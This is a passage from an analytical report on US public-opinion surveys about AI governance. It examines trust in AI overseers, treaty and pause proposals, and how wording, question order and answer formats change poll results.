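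This can't be the whole explanation, because support among Democrats alone fell by eight points. Support for five domestic proposals that appeared in both surveys changed by between −4 and +2 points, so the treaty lost more support than any of them. About three-quarters of each party still favoured the treaty.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

People who favour international rules in principle may not trust an international body to apply them. In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel about trust. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

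The survey then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could pick one answer from a list shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

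Given these facts, the share who chose "none of the above" must have been about 20% or more. If it had been only 15%, the partnerships would have had more than 42% between them, so at least one would have had over 21% and come first.

The respondents who chose "none of the above" probably include both people with no opinion and people who trust nobody on the list, and the survey can't separate them. Sargent and colleagues treat the answer as a way of giving no opinion, which is plausible for some respondents because there was no "don't know" option. But taken literally, it means the respondent trusts none of the options, and a person who thinks oversight is vital could easily distrust the government, companies and foreigners alike.

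To see which attitudes go with which answer, the researchers used a multinomial logit regression. This model compares the chance of picking each option with the chance of picking "none of the above":

ln(P(option) / P(none of the above)) = a + b₁ × monitoring + b₂ × US leadership + b₃ × concern about China + ...

The first three variables are ratings out of 10: how important it is to monitor AI, how important it is that the United States leads the world in AI, and how concerned the respondent would be if China led. The remaining terms cover age, income and sex. A coefficient b means that one extra point on a rating multiplies the odds of the option by e^b, if the other answers stay the same. For a multinational partnership, the monitoring coefficient is 0.208, so each extra point multiplies the odds by e^0.208, or 1.23, an increase of 23%. The table converts the other coefficients in the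 same way.

| Answer, compared with "none of the above" | Importance of monitoring | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | −4% (not significant) |
| Public-private partnership | +2% (not significant) | +28% | +4% (not significant) |
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |
| Foreign government | −31% | +27% | +12% (not significant) |
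| No oversight necessary | −27% | +31% | 0% (not significant) |

People who care more about monitoring lean towards multinational partnerships, which supports the idea that they see such bodies as serious overseers. Every number in the US leadership column is positive because people who consider US leadership important are more likely to choose something other than "none of the above". The increase is smallest for the multinational partnership, so its share among people who choose one of the named options should fall as they rate US leadership more important.

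Concern about China shifts choices more clearly in that direction. Each extra point of concern lowers the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by about 17% (1 − e^(−0.046 − 0.135)), and five extra points lower them by about 60%.

Sargent and colleagues conclude that the public is "broadly open" to arrangements that go beyond a single actor or nation. The survey doesn't fully support this conclusion. A public-private partnership may be entirely American, so only part of the partnership vote is support for international arrangements. Some respondents may also have thought "a multinational partnership" meant a group of multinational companies. The question was also about managing and operating AI, whereas an inspectorate would check systems that others operate. Somebody could trust American firms to run AI and still want foreign inspectors to check them, or the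 reverse.

The researchers also write that concern about monitoring is associated with support for multinational governance "even among" people who see AI as a national competition. Their published model can't show this because it estimates a single effect of that concern for the whole sample. Testing whether the effect holds among people worried about China would require an interaction term or a separate analysis of that group. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, suggesting that tensions between the US and China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by non-US institutions.

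The survey is evidence against the view that Americans would trust only their own government with advanced AI. But it does not show how many would accept an international body, because each respondent could name only a first choice. Someone who picked the US government might accept a multinational partnership as a second choice.

### International or national rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to choose between international and national regulation. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and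 apply at the national or international level. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers combine the features at random so that they can measure how much each one affects the choice.

A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. International regulation had an advantage of only about 3 points over national regulation. That average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals called for regulation at the same level, so the level could not affect the choice. Where the levels differed, the advantage was about 3 / 0.57, or 5 points, so the international proposal won roughly 53% of the time.

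The overall preference for international regulation was modest and varied by country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international regulation, while those in China favoured national regulation. Americans showed no clear preference, even on warfare, where the pooled preference for international rules was stronger. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern. Although 43.5% of the Americans failed a demanding attention check, the results across the seven countries hardly changed when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed it.

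This result is consistent with the majorities in the AIPI and Maryland polls, since a person can approve of an international agreement and be just as happy with a good national law. It does suggest that many Americans mainly want AI to be safe, and that the international part of a proposal isn't what attracts them. The experiment also used the word "international" very loosely. Technology firms could develop the rules, so choosing an international proposal did not mean choosing a treaty.

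Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that their country should work with others to solve global problems, "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Few AI polls mention a loss of sovereignty, but this question was about global problems in general. The researchers used it to compare groups, and found that people who agreed preferred international AI regulation, while people who disagreed had almost no preference between national and international regulation. So even people who put sovereignty first did not clearly reject international rules on AI, though they might react differently to a proposal that spelled out which powers their country would lose.

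### What a treaty would contain

Published drafts of a treaty on superintelligence are much more specific than any of these questions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, begins by forbidding countries to develop or seek to develop superintelligence. The most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under this plan, the United States and China would jointly lead the agreement through an Executive Council.

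The agreement would prohibit anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and developers would need approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing AI systems.

Governments would have to find the world's AI chips to enforce the cap. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

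The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (10²⁴ / 3⁵), which is below even the threshold for monitoring. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence on them. Countries that built superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, if those failed, other efforts to disrupt their work.

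The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that the monitoring could help authoritarian governments, though they think an uncontrolled race would help those governments more.

A few polls cover parts of the draft. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a survey by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress about a proposed American law. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, AIPI asked whether the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. The table lists the draft's main terms beside the closest question from the polls covered so far.

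| Term in the draft agreement | Closest question to American voters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI training worldwide | US law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams) | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Inspectors in American facilities | Treaty with an agency that inspects large AI projects (Kull and colleagues) | 77% in favour |
| Tracking and monitoring of all AI chips | Export controls on AI hardware and software for China, Russia and other adversaries (AI Policy Institute) | 64% support, 16% oppose |
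| Sanctions or disruption against countries that refuse | Use the US lead to stop any country, or build powerful AI as fast as possible (TIME) | 50% stop others, 23% build fast |
| Joint leadership with China | Whether working with China against catastrophic threats serves US security (余) | 79% yes |
| Ban on some AI research | None | – |
| A halt of possibly decades | None | – |
| Loss of the US lead, costs to industry and markets | Shared standards, after an argument that agreements could slow American AI (AI Policy Institute) | 55% support, 26% oppose |

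Of the draft's terms, inspection has the most direct support, though the inspectors in the Maryland survey would check safety rules rather than enforce a halt. The polling on chips matches the draft much less closely, because AIPI asked about keeping American technology from rivals, while the draft would put America's own chips under inspection. Someone who supports export controls to stay ahead of China could oppose the draft for the same reason.

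The Data for Progress result doesn't measure support for a treaty either. The bill would bind developers under American law and leave other countries free to continue. Some voters might reject it for that reason but accept a treaty that also binds China, while others might support a domestic law but refuse to give foreign officials any say, so support for a treaty could be higher or lower than 68%.

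None of these polls asked voters about a ban on research, a halt lasting decades, or limits on the chips that Americans may own. They also didn't ask about sanctions or sabotage against a country that refuses to join, or a council on which China has as much power as the United States. Some of these terms might not bother voters much, since hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips and few people work in AI research.

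Giving up the American lead is more likely to be a problem. In the RAND survey, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Scher and colleagues argue that the political will for their agreement would appear if people understood the danger. That might happen, and it fits with RAND's finding that people who care more about monitoring lean towards multinational partnerships. But 78% rated oversight highly, so at least half of the sample must have rated both oversight and American leadership highly. The survey did not ask them which they would give up.

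## How definitions, question order and answer formats change the results

Most of the polls compared so far differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one difference matters. A few pollsters have varied one part of a question at a time, or measured much the same opinion in several ways. They found that modest changes in wording move the answers by a few points, while changing what respondents have to do has a much larger effect. For example, nearly half of Americans say they are concerned that AI will end humanity, but only about one in 25 pick AI when asked for the most likely cause of humanity's end.

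### Question order and context

On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI. It first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It then described an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", called for a pause of at least six months in developing some large AI systems, and asked whether people supported a six-month pause. Finally, it asked how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023).

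YouGov found almost the same level of concern about AI ending humanity after it changed its questions and their order. Respondents to its first poll may have said they were concerned because they had just read about profound risks. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. Respondents first considered the end of humanity from any cause, then nine possible causes, including AI. They could also say it was impossible for AI to end humanity instead of rating their concern. In the second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, and the total of 46% was the same as in the first. Another 10% thought it impossible.

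This is good evidence that the open letter did not create the concern. Question order could still matter, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For instance, removing the letter may have lowered concern, while asking about the end of humanity first may have raised it.

The 46% also looks less striking beside the other threats in the second poll, where AI ranked fifth of nine. More respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%), a world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) or climate change (52%) ending humanity. Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%). One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine, so some people evidently say they are concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

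YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, without naming a cause, and only 43% were concerned. That is lower than the figure for AI and 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event (extinction by nuclear weapons) more likely than a general one that includes it (extinction from any cause). A named cause is easier to picture, so naming AI probably raises concern in any poll that asks about extinction by AI.

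### Three ways to ask about a pause

In the second poll, YouGov also ran a split-sample experiment, randomly giving each respondent one of three questions about the six-month pause. One didn't mention the open letter, another repeated the original wording, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had "enormous social and economic benefits". Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of saying that more than 1,000 had, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders.

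| Poll (April 2023) | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023), first poll | The letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | No letter | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | The letter and leaders who disagreed | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The experiment was too small to show this. Each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error for the difference between 57% and 61% is

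margin = 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333)

or about 7.5 points, even before any allowance for weighting. The observed difference is 4 points. Mentioning the letter could therefore have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by 3. The critics' argument seems to have cost only one point, but the data are also consistent with a cost of 8.

Suppose the letter really does raise support by 4 points. An experiment of this size would then have had less than a one in five chance of finding a difference larger than chance would explain. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance is

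n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 0.04²

or about 2,400, where 0.84 is the factor that corresponds to 80%. YouGov's first poll was easily large enough. Splitting its 20,810 respondents three ways would have given groups of about 6,900 and a margin of less than 2 points.

The experiment does rule out a very large effect. If support for a pause had come entirely from the prestige of 1,000 technology leaders, it would have collapsed in the group that never read about them.

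The biggest difference among YouGov's own results is between two groups that read the same question, with support falling from 69% to 61% within about a week. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for that comparison is a little over 5 points. YouGov notes that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter's release. The surrounding questions had also changed, and the second poll left out adults who are not citizens. Whatever the reason, the date and setting of this question seem to have mattered at least as much as its wording.

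Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain why it found only 51% support. That explanation is only partly convincing, because YouGov's version with the critics was also fairly neutral and got 60%. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, but about 20% of YouGov's respondents also took no side. Among people who did take a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% in this YouGov version. Differences between the samples may explain some of that gap, since Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies.

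### Rating, picking, naming and estimating

Answer formats produce much larger differences. The table shows how people responded when pollsters measured fear of extinction by AI in different ways.

| What respondents did | Where and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern (YouGov) | US, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rated the likelihood, with no time limit (YouGov) | US, 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
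| Rated the likelihood within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | US, 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rated the likelihood within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | US, 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Picked up to three likely causes from a list (YouGov) | Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
| Named three likely causes unprompted (Rethink Priorities) | Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Picked the single likeliest cause (Rethink Priorities) | US, 2023 | 4% picked AI |

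Concern about an outcome reflects both how bad it would be and how likely it is. Rethink Priorities points out that "concern" can also mean how anxious people feel, so it asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, yet a smaller share said they worried than said they were concerned when YouGov asked about the end of the human race. Many people who tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction probably don't think about it much otherwise.

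Likelihood ratings depend heavily on the deadline in the question. If a question sets no deadline, respondents may be thinking centuries ahead. Rethink Priorities' scale also included "slightly likely", which may have attracted people who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

Part of the rise from 9% to 22% may come from presenting the two deadlines together, as Rethink Priorities seems to have done. People who have just answered for 10 years can see that their answer for 50 years should be higher, while people who see only one deadline may pay little attention to it. In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One question, on automation and jobs, was randomly worded to mention 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. The answers did not differ detectably, according to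 the statistical tests in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

Lists remind people of dangers they might not have thought of. In August 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% mentioned AI or robots. About 17% had picked AI from YouGov's list the year before. Nearly everybody gave three answers in the open format, whereas YouGov's respondents picked about two on average, so every danger should have been named more often. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, but AI fell by almost half. In an earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, also in open answers.

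Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. The idea may not occur to people until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Its American poll provides weak evidence for the second. People guessed, on average, that 18% of the population considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Respondents who were hiding their own fears might have revealed them when guessing about other people, but respondents may also overestimate how worried everyone else is.

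Asking people to pick a single cause, by contrast, understates concern about AI. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance will pick nuclear war, as 42% did, and their answer won't show their concern about AI. So the 4% who chose AI is compatible with a good deal of fear about it.

Questions that ask for numerical probabilities have problems of their own. In another American survey, Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the most common answer was about 1%. From the same data, a campaigner could accurately say that the typical American sees a one in seven chance of extinction, and a sceptic that the most common answer is close to zero.

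People also tend to give middling numbers when they are unsure. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents estimated the likelihood, over the next 10 years, of 15 global risks, each defined as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The average probabilities ran from 45% to 69% and add up to 841%, which taken literally means the public expected about eight such disasters within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents were drawn to the middle option, 40–60%, and warn against reading the figures as absolute probabilities. The ranking is more informative, and harmful consequences of AI tied for last place with those of synthetic biology.

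People also seldom mention losing control when asked open questions about AI in general. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke into a microphone about how they felt about AI. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few said, without prompting, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control. Large majorities say AI could escape control when a pollster raises the possibility, but these answers suggest that it isn't the first thing most people think of.

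### Agree/disagree statements

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll included three statements about control. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch, 84% that there is a serious risk of losing control which Congress should address, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. In the eight questions that the institute groups as tests of support for federal oversight, the figures ranged from 59% to 78%.

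The gap is roughly what we would expect from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, because none of the control statements came with an objection, while the oversight questions included a counterargument or an alternative. The lowest figure, 59%, was for government safety testing of AI models, in a question that first presented critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower AI development.

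Question order may have helped too. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, the control statements followed seven other questions about AI, which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. All respondents seem to have answered in this order, so there is no comparison group that saw the statements first.

However, the two questions also differ in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. An off switch is a simple precaution, and the statement about it doesn't mention the government, whereas government testing gives power to officials whom many voters distrust. The off switch might well get more support even if both questions had the same format. To separate the two explanations, AIPI could have shown a random half of its sample the off-switch statement alone and shown the other half the same statement with an objection,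 for instance that hackers could use the switch to shut down hospitals. With about 500 people in each group, the poll could have detected a ten-point fall in support.

The statement about Congress is also what survey researchers call double-barrelled, because it combines a claim about the risk with one about Congress. A voter who thinks the risk is serious but expects Congress to make things worse has no accurate answer to give. Neither does a voter who doubts that the risk is serious but sees no harm in Congress looking into it. The topline doesn't show how many such voters there were or what they chose, so the 84% can't be read as the share who think the risk is serious or as the share who want Congress to act. In its report, AIPI labels the result "Congress should ensure the loss-of-control risk is addressed", which leaves out the claim about the risk.

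When asked whether they agreed or disagreed that AI "requires careful management", 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 and 91% in 2023. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, in *Preliminary Survey Results*, acknowledge that this kind of question "invites consent", and they trust the trend more than the level. That is sensible, because if the wording adds the same number of points in both years, the rise is still real. The share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%, which is hard to attribute to wording that stayed the same. The eight-point rise in overall agreement is less impressive, because "I don't know" answers fell by six points, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

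### What people take "AI" to mean

Changing the name of the technology has mixed effects. Zhang and Dafoe showed people a list of ten products and asked which ones used artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics, with one term chosen at random for each person. The term affected how often people chose every product except social robots. Among those who read "artificial intelligence", 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% picked driverless cars, but most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations. Many Americans in 2018 apparently took "AI" to mean machines that talk or move around.

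Such changes hardly affected agreement with the statement about careful management. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied its subject between AI, robots, and "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the averages were 1.49 for AI, 1.40 for robots and 1.46 for both, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People may feel the same about AI and robots, or they may have been responding mainly to the words "careful management", which are hard to oppose whatever the technology. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little from the answers about people's views of AI in particular.

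Definitions may matter more when a question is about harm. In early 2023, Monmouth University's polling institute described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. It suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a more frightening description should also have increased support for regulation. Only 55% of Monmouth's respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The answer options and the samples also differed.

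When a question doesn't define its terms, people may answer with different things in mind. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans evenly divided on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while the Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited than concerned. To find out why, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, but not Pew's, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time, and in that group 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered society at all, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

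Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. People were interviewed after they answered, so someone who already disliked AI may have brought up lost jobs to justify their answer. Also, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed in the replication with a statement on which Ipsos had found an even split. Respondents' different ideas of AI can't easily explain why the same wording got such different results in two samples of the general public.

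Naming the people at risk deals with this ambiguity more directly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about the risk to society and, separately, the risk to the average American. Of these adults, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% for the average American. The same people gave both answers, so the 14-point gap doesn't come from a difference between samples. Pew Research Center also asks separately about society and "you, personally" in its questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), and it asks respondents what type of AI first comes to mind. Pew varies the order of the answer options too, so that no option benefits from always coming first.

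Critics of AI coverage often criticize language that makes AI sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of 815 Americans without a background in computing. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants rated statements about losing control of AI on a five-point scale before and after reading.

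Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor:

BF₀₁ = P(data | the language has no effect) / P(data | it has an effect)

For loss of control, the Bayes factor across both technologies was 7.1, which means the data were about seven times as probable if the language made no difference as if it did. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence. For language models alone, which are the subject of most warnings about losing control, the factor was 1.9, which is inconclusive. The experiment also tested a single reading session, while people encounter such language for years.

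The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than their style. Agreement about loss of control fell in every group because the statements after the reading were more extreme. For example, an earlier statement was that people may rely on AI too much, while a later one was that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. But the average fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models, compared with 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. The human-like and plain versions of the language-model articles differed by 0.12. One of these articles was about how poorly anyone understands the models, which probably made the later statements more believable.

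The other 97 participants read explicit warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The formal test for loss of control was inconclusive, but it compared their earlier answers with their answers to the more extreme statements, so it could have missed an increase in fear. Their agreement fell by only 0.14 points, less than in any other group. A poll that describes the dangers of AI before asking about them may therefore get more worried answers than one that doesn't, even if the description is accurate.

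### Which results recur

The best reply to these concerns is that the broad results recur across surveys. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, but they also find general support across the literature for careful management, regulation and international governance. In all five results from April 2023, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, even though two organisations ran the polls and the wordings ranged from a bare question to one with counterarguments.

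Such agreement is most convincing when the formats differ, because polls that all use one-sided statements would share the same bias. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults from a probability panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The question was balanced, so acquiescence can't explain the result. Of those surveyed, 65% said too little and only 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little and 7% said too much.

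Opinion on AI also looks fairly stable compared with opinion on immigration. In a poll of 1,035 adults by Strength In Numbers, a polling newsletter, 45% supported an "amnesty program" for people who had entered the country illegally. But 76% supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Some of that difference is about policy, since only the second proposal sets conditions. No wording tested in these AI experiments changed support nearly as much, although none included a word as loaded as "amnesty".

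The results that recur across polls support the conclusion that many more Americans want AI regulated than want it left alone, and that far more would have accepted a short pause in 2023 than would have opposed one. The size of the majority for a pause is unclear, since Rethink Priorities found only 51% in support. Extinction by AI consistently ranks low among people's fears, whether they rate the dangers, pick from a list or write down their own.

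## How the alternatives on offer change support for a ban or a pause

A percentage "for a ban" is hard to interpret without knowing what else respondents could choose. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times, and the whole sample seems to have answered both questions.

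### How 63% and 21% fit together

AIPI described three policies and asked about them two at a time. Under "no regulation", developers would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. Under the "ban", building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal until research proved such systems safe.

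| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

AIPI asked voters about all three pairs of policies. Guardrails beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beat no regulation, so voters as a group rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Democrats, Republicans and independents each rank them in the same order. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual voter is consistent, but that didn't happen here.

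Individual voters may not share the group's ranking, which puts guardrails first, the ban second and nothing last. Since 66% preferred guardrails to the ban and 63% preferred the ban to nothing, between 29% (66 + 63 − 100) and 63% of voters hold the full ranking.

We can say more if we assume that voters place the three policies on a scale of strictness and like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Then the 21% who prefer the ban to guardrails also prefer it to no regulation, and the 8% who prefer no regulation to guardrails also prefer it to the ban. Subtracting these two groups from the last row of the table gives

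63 − 21 = 42 for the ban, and 17 − 8 = 9 for no regulation.

Among everyone else, most of whom favour guardrails, the ban therefore wins by more than four to one. These voters would rather have too much regulation than too little. They make up about two-thirds of the 63% who back the ban, although they did not choose it when guardrails were an option.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) writes that the 63% "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right about most of the 63%, but a ban could still be a close second choice for these voters, and forced choices don't measure how close. If Congress could not agree on standards and voters had to choose between a ban and nothing, the 63% would be the more relevant figure. In 2024, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, drew a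 stronger conclusion from its polling, that stopping AI development "is not seen as an option". The 2026 results don't support this, because most voters would accept a temporary stop, although most also prefer something milder.

### What each option promised

The comparison with a ban may make guardrails look better than they are, because AIPI told respondents that guardrails would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI "from evading human control". Anyone who believed this could choose guardrails and expect both protection from loss of control and more powerful AI. But many people want a ban because they doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails. AIPI's report notes that supporters of regulation call keeping AI under human control "an unsolved problem", but the question did not mention this argument. The 66% to 21% result is therefore best understood as a preference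 for working guardrails over a ban.

The two policies could have the same effect. If the law required companies to prevent their models from evading human control, and no company could show that it had done so, nobody could legally release a more powerful model. In its question, AIPI didn't say what would happen in that case.

Another result from the same poll suggests that many respondents did not see the two policies as opposites. As the previous section described, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is a conditional ban, much like the one that only 21% chose over guardrails. At least 61% of the sample (82 − 21) therefore agreed with the statement without choosing the ban. Some of them may object to AI smarter than humans but not to AI that is merely more powerful than today's. Others probably thought guardrails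 would meet the condition.

No regulation, meanwhile, was a weak opponent. The institute's report says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but these three questions contain only descriptions of policies. The description of no regulation doesn't mention faster innovation or lower costs, and the only consequence it gives is that users would take all the blame. Lighter regulation did better in AIPI's other forced choices, where it had more to recommend it:

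- Helping American companies develop AI quickly got 19%, and more safety review by the government got 69%.
- Light-touch oversight, with the government stepping in mainly after problems occur, got 20%, and formal review before release got 68%.
- Voluntary testing got 22%, and required testing got 65%.
- Safety standards led by companies got 24%, and standards led by the government got 62%.

All four of these lighter options got more than twice the 8% that no regulation got against guardrails. The stricter options also differed, so we can't attribute the whole change to the lighter options. But AIPI's most favourable figure for oversight, 78%, comes from the comparison with the least attractive alternative.

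A longer list of options can also make a strict policy look moderate. In an earlier survey, the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, voters chose among four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. Most voters (80%) chose mandatory safety measures, which would let companies release a new model only after a government board had certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. This is a demanding policy, arguably more so than the guardrails of June 2026, but it fell between a full pause and free development. People without a firm view tend to pick a middle answer, which probably increased support for the policy.

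### The same ban on data centres

AIPI repeated the exercise with two questions about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. One option in each question was to ban companies from building new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centres. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on the AI systems, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centres.

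Because the ban was worded identically in both questions, the 19-point fall is the closest these polls come to a controlled demonstration that the alternative offered affects support for a ban. At least 19% of respondents must have chosen the ban in the first question but not in the second.

AIPI doesn't seem to have assigned the two versions at random, so this wasn't a proper experiment. Respondents apparently answered both, and in between they were asked whether they preferred data centres with guardrails (73%) or without (6%). Someone who had just picked guardrails may have picked them again to be consistent. The alternative also changed in several ways at once, adding safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining, so some of the people who switched may have done so for the retraining.

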